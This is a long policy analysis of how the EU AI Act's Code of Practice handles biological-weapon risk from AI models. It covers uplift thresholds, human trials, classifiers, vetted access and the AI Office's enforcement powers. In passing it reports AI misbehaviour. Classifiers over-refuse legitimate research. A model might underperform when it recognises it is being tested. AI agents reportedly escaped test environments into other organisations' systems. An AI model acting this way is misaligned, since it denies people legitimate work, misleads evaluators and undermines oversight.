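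CB-2 had a different problem. Anthropic conceded that, "at face value", the wording would already cover Opus 4.7 and many other models, since they gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It considered this reading too literal and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. The May revision followed.

This is in tension with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. Anthropic could reply that its judgement rests on measurements, including test scores and trials with human participants, and that only the final step depends on argument. A regulator might accept that, because the Code doesn't specify how directly measurements must determine whether a model has reached a tier. But careful people could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached CB-1, which makes it difficult for outsiders to show that Anthropic's judgement is wrong.

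Companies have partly dealt with this by acting before they are sure. Anthropic provisionally treated CB-1 as crossed, as a precaution. This is close to what the Code means by a safety margin, and it makes companies less open to the charge that they explained away a worrying result. But legitimate users may face restrictions because of a capability that nobody has demonstrated.

### An attempt at a common threshold

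Anterola and colleagues wanted to replace these differing phrases with a common minimum that outsiders could check. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. The researchers began with expected harm over a year:

**risk = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

AI could increase any of the three terms by encouraging more people to try, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making a success more harmful. The researchers find AI's contribution by subtracting the risk without AI from the risk with it. For biology, they measure harm in casualties and focus on the probability of success.

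The study also calculates that probability by multiplying others. It divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the probability of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Chatbots can supply the information that some stages mostly depend on, but they have so far been less useful for stages that depend on materials, equipment or practical skill.

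In an invented example, an attack has three stages, and a beginner without a chatbot has a 0.2 chance of completing the first, 0.05 the second and 0.1 the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If a chatbot raises the chance at the first stage to 0.8 and doesn't help with the other two, the total becomes 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.004.

The chance of success has quadrupled, but only from 0.1% to 0.4%, so 996 out of every 1,000 attempts would still fail. Has the chatbot "significantly" lowered the barriers to entry, in the words of the Code?

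A company could argue that it has not, because the two later barriers still stop almost everyone and the planning stage was never the main protection. But if there were ten attempts a year and each success killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 4,000 a year. That increase is hard to dismiss under the AI Act's definition of risk, even though the percentages are small.

The same model with the same test results could be dangerous under one baseline and harmless under another. If last year's chatbots had already raised the first figure to 0.8, the new model would add no risk under a baseline that included them, but it would still quadruple the risk under OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021.

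The stage at which a model helps also matters. A fourfold gain has the same effect on the total at any stage, but the first stage can improve at most fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, while the second could improve twentyfold. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a threshold to depend on gains at the difficult practical stages. They argue that models already perform close to the maximum on planning, so new ones can add little there. Under their rule, the chatbot in the invented example would not cross the threshold, even though it quadrupled the risk, because all of its help came at the planning stage.

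Multiplying the stages' probabilities can also make an attack look harder than it is. If there were two independent ways to complete the second stage, each with a 0.05 chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, nearly doubling the total risk. The study allows for alternative routes at two of its six stages.

### Why the study set no biological threshold

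The researchers did propose a minimum threshold for cyberattacks. Testers can give a model a simulated corporate network to attack and count how often it completes the whole operation. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Models from two months earlier had never completed it.

They found no equivalent for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern history that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three terms of the formula, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

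The study then looked for a test that could stand in for this record. The test would need to leave room for models to improve, have support from several organisations, and cover the whole sequence of stages. None of the candidates met all three conditions:

- The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, asks about practical laboratory problems. Leading models score around 52% and human experts about 22%, so there is still room for improvement, but the test covers only one part of the sequence.
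- OpenAI's long-form questions on biological threats cover planning, and models already score close to the maximum.
- Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to the whole sequence, but outsiders can't repeat them and no other company uses the same method.

The rest is a plan for a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates, including their uncertainty. A model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios, it multiplied the chance of success by more than an agreed factor, such as two, and the gains came at the practical stages. Experts haven't yet made the estimates for those stages.

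The absence of a number doesn't show that the risk is low. The researchers warn that the practical barriers may be weakening as AI systems get better at designing experiments and as laboratories automate more of the work. In one project, AI agents helped design 92 antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19, which worked in laboratory tests. That was beneficial medical research, and none of the projects the study reviews demonstrates a complete path to a weapon. Still, they give reason to doubt that the probabilities at the practical stages will stay low.

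### What trials with people have found

The most direct evidence on practical skills comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. One group had access to AI chatbots and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence, which was 5.2% with chatbots and 6.6% without.

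That is a difference of one person, four against five, which is too small to show that chatbots make novices worse. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that chatbots made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a moderate handicap, no effect or a large benefit.

Small effects on each task could compound over several stages. If a factor of 1.4 applied to each stage in the invented example, the overall chance of success would be about 2.7 times as high. It would be about 0.4 times its original level at the lower end of the interval and 18 times at the upper end. A company could not determine from that range whether its model doubled the risk.

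The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now out of date. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from that period, scored around 35% and 41% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. Higher scores may not mean more help with laboratory work, since the 2025 models already beat human experts on the test but made little measurable difference to novices. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

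Newer studies have mostly examined written plans. In Amazon's study, one group planned an attack scenario with a search engine and then revised the plan with the model's help. A second group had only the search engine, and a third used the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Gupta and colleagues report that the model's instructions were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's, but they confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological weapons. For biology, the model did not meet their criteria.

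An earlier RAND Corporation study, using models from the summer of 2023, also found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot. Both results concern planning, so they provide little evidence about the laboratory stages.

Anthropic's own trials have come closest to a threshold. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those who did not. With Claude Opus 4.5 the figure rose to 1.97, just under the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may not be real. A model might also perform worse if it recognised that it was being tested.

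Companies still have to decide what to do with results like these before each release. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but it treated the model as High.

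## How thresholds become refusals, filters and vetted access

Once a company decides to treat a model as dangerous, it has to choose safeguards. Measure 5.1 of the safety chapter gives eight examples, and four matter most for biology: filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. None of the eight mentions a topic in biology. These tools were not new to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) in the same month as the Code, and noted there that all its member firms had already outlined their own safeguards.

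Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", as Samwald and colleagues put it, so they should still work when someone tries to trick the model or retrain it. It sets no matching standard of precision, and the preference for targeted methods appears only in recital (f). A signatory therefore has a clearer duty to stop a determined attacker than to avoid blocking the virologist in Nairobi.

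### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The developer decides which texts to drop, but software has to do most of the sorting because training sets are too large for people to read. The virologist might then get a vague or mistaken answer instead of a refusal. She couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information by chance or by design, so she would have nothing to contest.

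The Code's example of data filtering is not biological: it covers data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached an answer. But signatories must describe all their safety mitigations and the limitations of those mitigations to the AI Office, so the AI Office should at least learn of any biology filter they use.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, proposed where such a filter should stop. They work mainly at SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, and they sort biological content into three tiers:

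- "Catastrophe Avoidance" is a very narrow set of high-risk topics, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. Developers would leave this material out of the training data, and models would refuse to discuss it with general users.
- "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) covers research methods that have legitimate uses but notable potential for misuse. Only verified scientists would get answers.
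- "Related Biology" covers harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

A general explanation of why one strain infects human cells more easily than another probably belongs in the open tier, but the answer to a detailed follow-up question might not.

Marshall and colleagues reserve data filtering for the narrowest tier, which makes sense because filtering affects every user. A company can relax a refusal for a vetted scientist, but it would have to train a different model to provide knowledge that filtering had removed.

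### Training the model to refuse

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and train it to decline certain requests. The developer chooses the topics and lists them for the AI Office under Measure 7.1. The model has to generalise from its training examples, so the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers is blurry. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same biology tasks several times in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, and the models did not always refuse consistently.

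Companies also differ in which questions their models refuse. Marshall and colleagues compared 52 models and found that Anthropic's were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. The virologist's question is conceptual, so whether she gets an answer could depend as much on which chatbot she uses as on how she words it.

A strict model can still have gaps. In the same comparison, 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered were on a single high-risk theme, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

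The virologist would usually see this kind of refusal, and she could rephrase her question or explain her work. But the model can't check her explanation, and a dishonest user could give the same one. The virologist might also not notice the safeguard, because one example in Measure 5.1 is training a model to "provide unhelpful responses".

### Classifiers around the model

A classifier here is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that reads a conversation and blocks it if the content falls into a restricted area. It can therefore stop a request that the model would have answered. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself declined 4% of legitimate research tasks, while the provider's filter blocked 40% before the model could process them.

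Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company writes a "constitution" of rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, prepares training data from those rules and trains a classifier on it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology queries because its own assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

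In August, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic rewrote the rules so that many more everyday health and education questions would get through. The classifier still blocks dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. As a safety margin, it also blocks some questions from legitimate users that are very likely harmless.

The virologist's question would probably trigger this classifier, but she might still get an answer, because Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a less capable model that can often respond. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, she would see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model had answered. She could report a mistake through a feedback button, which could help improve the classifier but wouldn't guarantee a decision on her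 own case.

She might still not know what caused the block, because the classifier reads everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so a paper she uploaded could have set it off. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says biology has one of its lowest false-positive rates, but the page does not give the rates.

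A company can also limit a model without telling anyone. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". That case didn't concern biology, but Measure 5.1 doesn't require companies to tell users when a safeguard has affected their answer.

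### Checks on the account

Some safeguards depend on who or where users are, regardless of what they ask. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in certain countries, and it bans accounts that get around the restriction. This is much less precise than a biology filter because it treats a schoolteacher and a weapons scientist in the same country alike. Blocked users can see that the service is unavailable, but they can't get access by describing their research. A company that can block a whole country could, in principle, also apply different biology filters in different countries.

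Governments can also decide who gets access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with more restricted availability. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the company had only 90 minutes to comply.

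The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions because it was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards and find software vulnerabilities. While the restrictions were in force, the virologist would have lost access to Fable 5 for a reason unrelated to biology or the Code. The department has since lifted them but keeps the right to reimpose them.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate work

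Two groups published tests of legitimate biology requests in July 2026, and Anthropic released a figure for its own products in August.

| Who measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 benign questions, 52 models, 10 attempts per question | Most models refused less than 2%; the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 23.7% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 research tasks, 16 combinations of model and agent software, 3 attempts per task | 7% to 74% refused |
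| Anthropic | Tests across its own products | About 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model after the August update |

The first two tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Marshall and colleagues asked models single questions, without tools. Most models rarely refused harmless questions, and the strictest models' mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones. The virologist works in such a subject, so the low average refusal rate may not apply to her.

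Wintermute and colleagues, most of whom work at the companies LatchBio and American Wetware, tested AI agents on longer tasks, such as analysing data files. A refusal at any step can end the whole task. They adapted 61 legitimate tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The models refused between 1% and 62% of the fictional tasks.

Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One legitimate task asked for molecules that would bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research, and the word "toxin" could trigger a filter. A hazardous counterpart used ordinary laboratory language, and only an attached file revealed its danger. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers concluded that the filters reacted mainly to the wording of a request.

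The 74% figure isn't strictly a false-positive rate. Wintermute and colleagues stress that an ideal agent might reasonably refuse some of the legitimate tasks because they have dual-use features. They also kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, so the comparison is harder for filters than a mixture of ordinary requests would be. They did not test Fable 5.

Anthropic's 85% is harder to interpret. It covers all biology requests that the system passed to a weaker model, whether or not the classifier was right to stop them. It is also a relative reduction, so the new classifier would stop 6 of every 100 biology requests if the original had stopped 40, and 12 if the original had stopped 80.

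Researchers have also complained. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a press report from June 2026, quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that the classifier silently switched him to an older model at the start of "essentially every session", including one in which he had typed only a greeting. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* mentions other users whose sessions stopped mid-task. These reports show that the problem affected people doing legitimate work, but not how common it was. The June article noted that even a small percentage of an estimated 18 to 30 million users could produce many complaints.

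Some evidence suggests that models can achieve the precision recital (f) favours. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, weeks after their first test, its refusals of dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions had changed by no more than about two percentage points.

In the same retest, GPT-5.5 had become less strict by 15 points and xAI's Grok 4.20 by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8 had barely changed. The virologist could therefore ask a model with the same name the same question in May and July and get different answers.

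### Why a topic doesn't reveal intent

The Code's clause covers attacks and accidents, but a classifier mostly detects topics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five biological cases that show how poorly a topic can indicate the risk of either.

Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. Such work can help scientists recognise a threatening natural strain early or develop vaccines, but it can also produce a dangerous strain. In one of the two, Anthropic also saw a risk of serious laboratory accidents. The third was a grant application to study how certain viruses evade the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. The last two involved designing toxins computationally, largely for medical purposes such as pain relief.

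Anthropic describes the people involved as "working scientists" and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

The classifiers treated the five projects differently. They blocked the first scientist's requests for help with a grant application. They confined the second scientist to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help over thousands of messages. The third got a complete grant application from Opus 5 in about an hour, because the request focused on weakening the virus, which the classifiers did not block. The classifiers largely did not impede the toxin projects. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

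Anthropic was suspicious mostly because of the circumstances. One project was due to take place at a military research institute. Users had disguised their locations or bought access through resellers, and one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of biological agents vague in progress reports. Even these signs are ambiguous. For example, a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide her location to use Claude for any purpose. In the toxin cases, Anthropic said the bans were for evading its regional restrictions.

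Bans also have limited effect. In the first case, the operator of the reselling platform returned within days and began sending sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models.

Anthropic selected the cases and withheld the details outsiders would need to check its interpretation. A broader search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical research and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It was already building such a programme, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the five cases do support its point about intent.

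Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, responded to the report by calling for global rules, according to Axadle Times. She cited the AI Act as an example of regional regulation. The Code lets the company decide which scientists it can trust.

### Vetted access

Trusted access gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Measure 5.1 lists "limiting API access to vetted users" as one of its examples (an API lets customers connect their own software to a model) but gives no criteria for vetting.

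The same model can therefore behave differently for different people. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access. Its successor is open to vetted life scientists, who can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

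Vetted access could be the virologist's best route to a full answer. Her application would give Anthropic evidence that a chatbot doesn't normally have, such as her employer and field of research. She would also know that a restriction existed and where to ask for an exception.

But the people deciding would be in the United States. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* described the access programme for its Mythos-class models as a partnership with the US government, and the company had already enrolled its first participants by then. The US government therefore has a more direct part in deciding which biologists get the strongest models than the Code gives the AI Office. Applicants may also have little room to object. The rules of a separate Anthropic programme, which gives researchers free credits, require a biosecurity assessment and make the company's decisions "final and binding".

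The five cases show how difficult vetting would be. All of them involved working scientists, and Anthropic described the influenza researcher's institutional setting as credible, so proof of employment would not have been enough. Anthropic wants to combine information about accounts and institutions with retained user data so that it can look for misuse over time. A scientist with unpublished results or confidential patient data might not agree to data retention.

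*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter's paper for the non-profit NTI, addresses a similar problem with specialised AI tools for biology. It recommends stricter access for riskier tools and "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for deciding who is a legitimate user. It also treats fair access as a goal to balance against security. A scientist at a small university may have fewer publications and less paperwork than one at a famous institute but be no more dangerous. If a company relies on reputation because it is easy to check, the virologist could be at a disadvantage even though the rules don't mention Kenya.

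### Judging safeguards in each setting

With so many layers, a single statement that a model is safe can be misleading. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report whether their safeguards are adequate in each major deployment setting. The same model might have different protections in a public chatbot, on another company's cloud platform and in a trusted-access programme.

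Anthropic's August classifier update for Fable 5 reached the company's own apps and developer platform before it reached the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. During that time, a harmless biology question could have gone through on one service and set off the classifier on another.

Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, a signatory describes the versions of its model and how their safeguards differ. Under Measure 7.2, it justifies why the model's risks are acceptable, but the measure doesn't expressly require a separate justification for each setting. GovAI's proposal would require one.

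The report makes seven recommendations, two of which concern comparisons between companies. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results by category of biological risk, including false-positive rates on benign prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. Under two other recommendations, companies would specify how protections must strengthen as a model's uplift grows, even within one capability tier, and explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings.

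GovAI's final two recommendations are that companies introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science, and that they add oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions. For example, a vetted virologist might get a direct answer from a model with fewer filters, while the company monitored her use more closely than an ordinary customer's.

The false-positive figures would fill a gap in Measure 7.3, which calls for signatories to describe the limitations of their safeguards. The example it gives is about detecting undesirable model behaviour and doesn't mention users who lose legitimate help. With comparable figures, the AI Office could tell whether one company's filter stops far more harmless questions than another's while catching no more dangerous ones, which would give it a basis for applying the word "unduly" in recital (f). However,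 GovAI's recommendations aren't binding, and its report hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

A shared benchmark also needs someone to decide which prompts are benign. SecureBio's benchmark is already used outside the organisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used all 542 of its prompts to test a new model, and warned that a high refusal rate does not show what is lost when a model refuses legitimate requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and agreed on their classification over three rounds of review. If regulators or other developers adopted the benchmark, the specialists' judgement would help determine which of the virologist's questions count as harmless.

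## How the AI Office can give the clause its own meaning

Companies are the first to decide what the biological clause means, and the AI Office supervises them. The Office can't change the clause on its own, but it can ask how a company reached its conclusions, test the model itself and have the company strengthen its safeguards. It also buys its own biology tests and issues guidance. Over time, these may do more than any order to settle how much help counts as "significantly" lowering the barriers.

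### What the powers allow

The European Commission calls the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice. Before August 2026, it wrote that they would continue, and perhaps intensify, once the formal powers took effect. In one of these dialogues, staff could tell a company that its baseline for uplift was too generous. If the company then rewrote its Framework, the standard would have changed without any public decision.

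The formal powers are for cases in which talks are not enough.

| Article of the AI Act | Power | Possible use for biology |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model | The panel warns that a model gives dangerous help that its provider has missed |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | It asks for the full results of an uplift study |
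| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, or the Commission can appoint experts to do so | It runs its own virology tests |
| 93 | The Commission can request risk mitigation, or have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It asks for a stricter filter |
| 101 | The Commission can impose fines | It fines a company that refuses access to its model |

Under Article 92, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. It can then carry out the evaluation if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the panel. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

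The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

In a hypothetical case, a company reports that its new model is below its biological tier. A model reaches the tier when beginners do twice as well with it as without it, and the company's trial found that they did 1.5 times as well. The AI Office asks for the underlying data and learns that the trial had only 20 participants. It considers this too few and commissions its own study, which finds that beginners did 2.3 times as well.

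The company could dispute the method, but it might prefer to settle. Article 93 allows the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with a provider and, if the provider offers commitments on risk mitigation, to make them binding by decision. The company might offer to treat the model as above the tier and use larger trials in future. The decision would bind only that company, and the clause would still contain no number. But if competitors heard about the decision, they would know what the AI Office considers an adequate trial and would have good reason to treat it as the standard.

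In that case, the virologist in Nairobi would face a stricter filter. The AI Office's formal powers mostly favour stricter filtering, because Article 55 doesn't oblige companies to answer legitimate questions. The Office could press a company to block more, but it would struggle to find a company in breach for blocking too much.

The new complaint channels don't change this. The AI Office has opened a tool for reporting alleged infringements by providers of the AI systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those systems include ones a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally cover a chatbot. The virologist might therefore be able to file a complaint, but she would have to name an infringement, and giving an unhelpful answer doesn't count as an infringement.

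### The first requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems. The Commission also asked how much access companies give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separate requests concerned copyright.

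Accounts differ on the date of the requests. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which fits Euractiv's statement that the Commission had acted that week. Mätzler was also closer to the events, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

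There is also some confusion about whether companies had to reply, partly because the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies needn't answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. But these letters went to providers of general-purpose models, which must answer under Article 91. Virkkunen had said in advance that requests for information "will become mandatory" once the powers took effect, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

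Mondaq writes that a company can be fined for ignoring a request, while Euractiv describes a second request before the company risks a fine. The requests are binding, and the Commission would probably contact a company that ignored the first one again before fining it.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the questions on safety, and about twenty the questions on copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Some leading developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue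 with them.

The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe.

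Biology has had a minor place in this. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October Virkkunen said current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described the development of biological weapons as a more serious risk for the future. The questions about evaluators and monitoring still matter for biology, because companies would use the same procedures to detect dangerous biological abilities.

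The incidents also show how the AI Office can interpret the Act while enforcing it. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The article predicts legal disputes over this broad reading. The AI Office could likewise announce its reading of "accidents" or "related weapons or materials" when a case arises. A company that disagreed could go to the EU courts, which have the final say on what the Act means.

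### The biology tests that the Commission is buying

The AI Office needs tests to evaluate a model under Article 92, but public ones are of limited use. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used general benchmarks according to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. Most of the relevant questions concerned a few tendencies, above all making things up. The study found no questions on some capabilities linked to loss of control, such as evading human oversight. A specialist test such as the Virology Capabilities Test covers its own subject much better, but a regulator could not seriously assess CBRN risk from the scores that companies usually advertise.

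The Commission has therefore paid for its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it belonged to the consortium that had won the CBRN lot of a Commission tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium. The other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio is to do four things:

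- It will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's assessment framework.
- It will develop new tests for biological threat scenarios that existing ones don't cover.
- It will check the quality of the tests and measure how well human experts do on them.
- It will build the technical systems for running the tests consistently on different models.

The third task could have the most influence on the clause, because a score means little without something to compare it with. If the Commission's tests compare models with experts, expert performance may become the natural reference point for "significantly". Leading models already beat human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so they would have met that standard some time ago. A comparison with beginners who have internet access would measure something different and might lead to a different conclusion.

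A test could become the clause's working definition without anyone intending it. Suppose the AI Office runs a set of 300 questions on every new model. It doesn't follow up on a model that scores 45%, but it requests more information about one that scores 60%. After a few rounds, companies would notice roughly which scores lead to requests. They might build similar tests, aim to stay below 50%, or add safeguards whenever a model went above it. A score of 50% would then define the clause in practice, although neither the Act nor the Code mentions the test.

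Few people could check whether the test deserved that role. There are good reasons to keep the questions private. Companies could train their models on published questions, or train them to fail those questions in particular, and some questions might themselves point to dangerous methods. Without seeing them, though, the virologist could not tell whether the test measured skill at making weapons or at ordinary virology. Many of the problems in the Virology Capabilities Test could come up in her own work.

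The AI Office could reduce this problem without releasing the questions. It could publish the topics, the scoring method, the human baselines and a few harmless examples, or let scientists from different regions review the full set in confidence. The confidential review would matter more to the virologist, because a description of a test can't show whether it treats routine work in her field as a warning sign.

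SecureBio's role also concentrates influence in one organisation. Its staff wrote most of BioTIER, which sorts biological questions into open and restricted tiers. Outside developers have used its benchmark, and it had already won a contract for biological tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is partly because few groups have the necessary expertise. But if the European and American governments and the companies all use SecureBio's tests, they will share its mistakes, and agreement between them will be weaker evidence that the line is in the right place.

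According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also working on its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it. It has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

### Who may evaluate a model for a company

Companies will probably continue to arrange most external testing themselves. Virkkunen said that providers of very capable models are obliged to use external experts, although the Code allows exceptions. Giving evaluators access to a model has little value if the company can choose friendly or inexperienced ones.

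The AI Office has proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, an evaluator should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The participants were broadly positive but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and managerial independence.

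That point could be difficult in biology. A company that pays an evaluator has some financial influence over them, even if the contract forbids interference. Excluding everyone who takes money from AI companies would leave fewer people who understand both virology and AI models. The AI Office could accept a paid evaluator on conditions, for instance that the company may not end the contract because of an unwelcome result.

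The choice of evaluators also affects the meaning of the clause. Evaluators who specialise in weapons may consider an answer dangerous when working virologists would call it ordinary. A scoring system that rewards experience with systemic-risk tests would probably favour the weapons specialists, most of whom are likely to work in Europe and North America. Under the proposal, evaluators should bring "domain expertise", which the AI Office could read as including people with a background in virology.

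The scores would apply only to evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92. The Act has separate requirements for both groups.

### What GovAI wants to change

The most detailed proposals for the biological part of the Code come from GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026. It argues that providers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office, and it identifies three resulting gaps:

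- Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results.
- Companies mostly evaluate the version of a model that they offer to the public and pay less consistent attention to other settings, such as trusted-access programmes.
- The AI Office sees little of how companies monitor new biological findings, pass them on internally and respond to them, before and after release.

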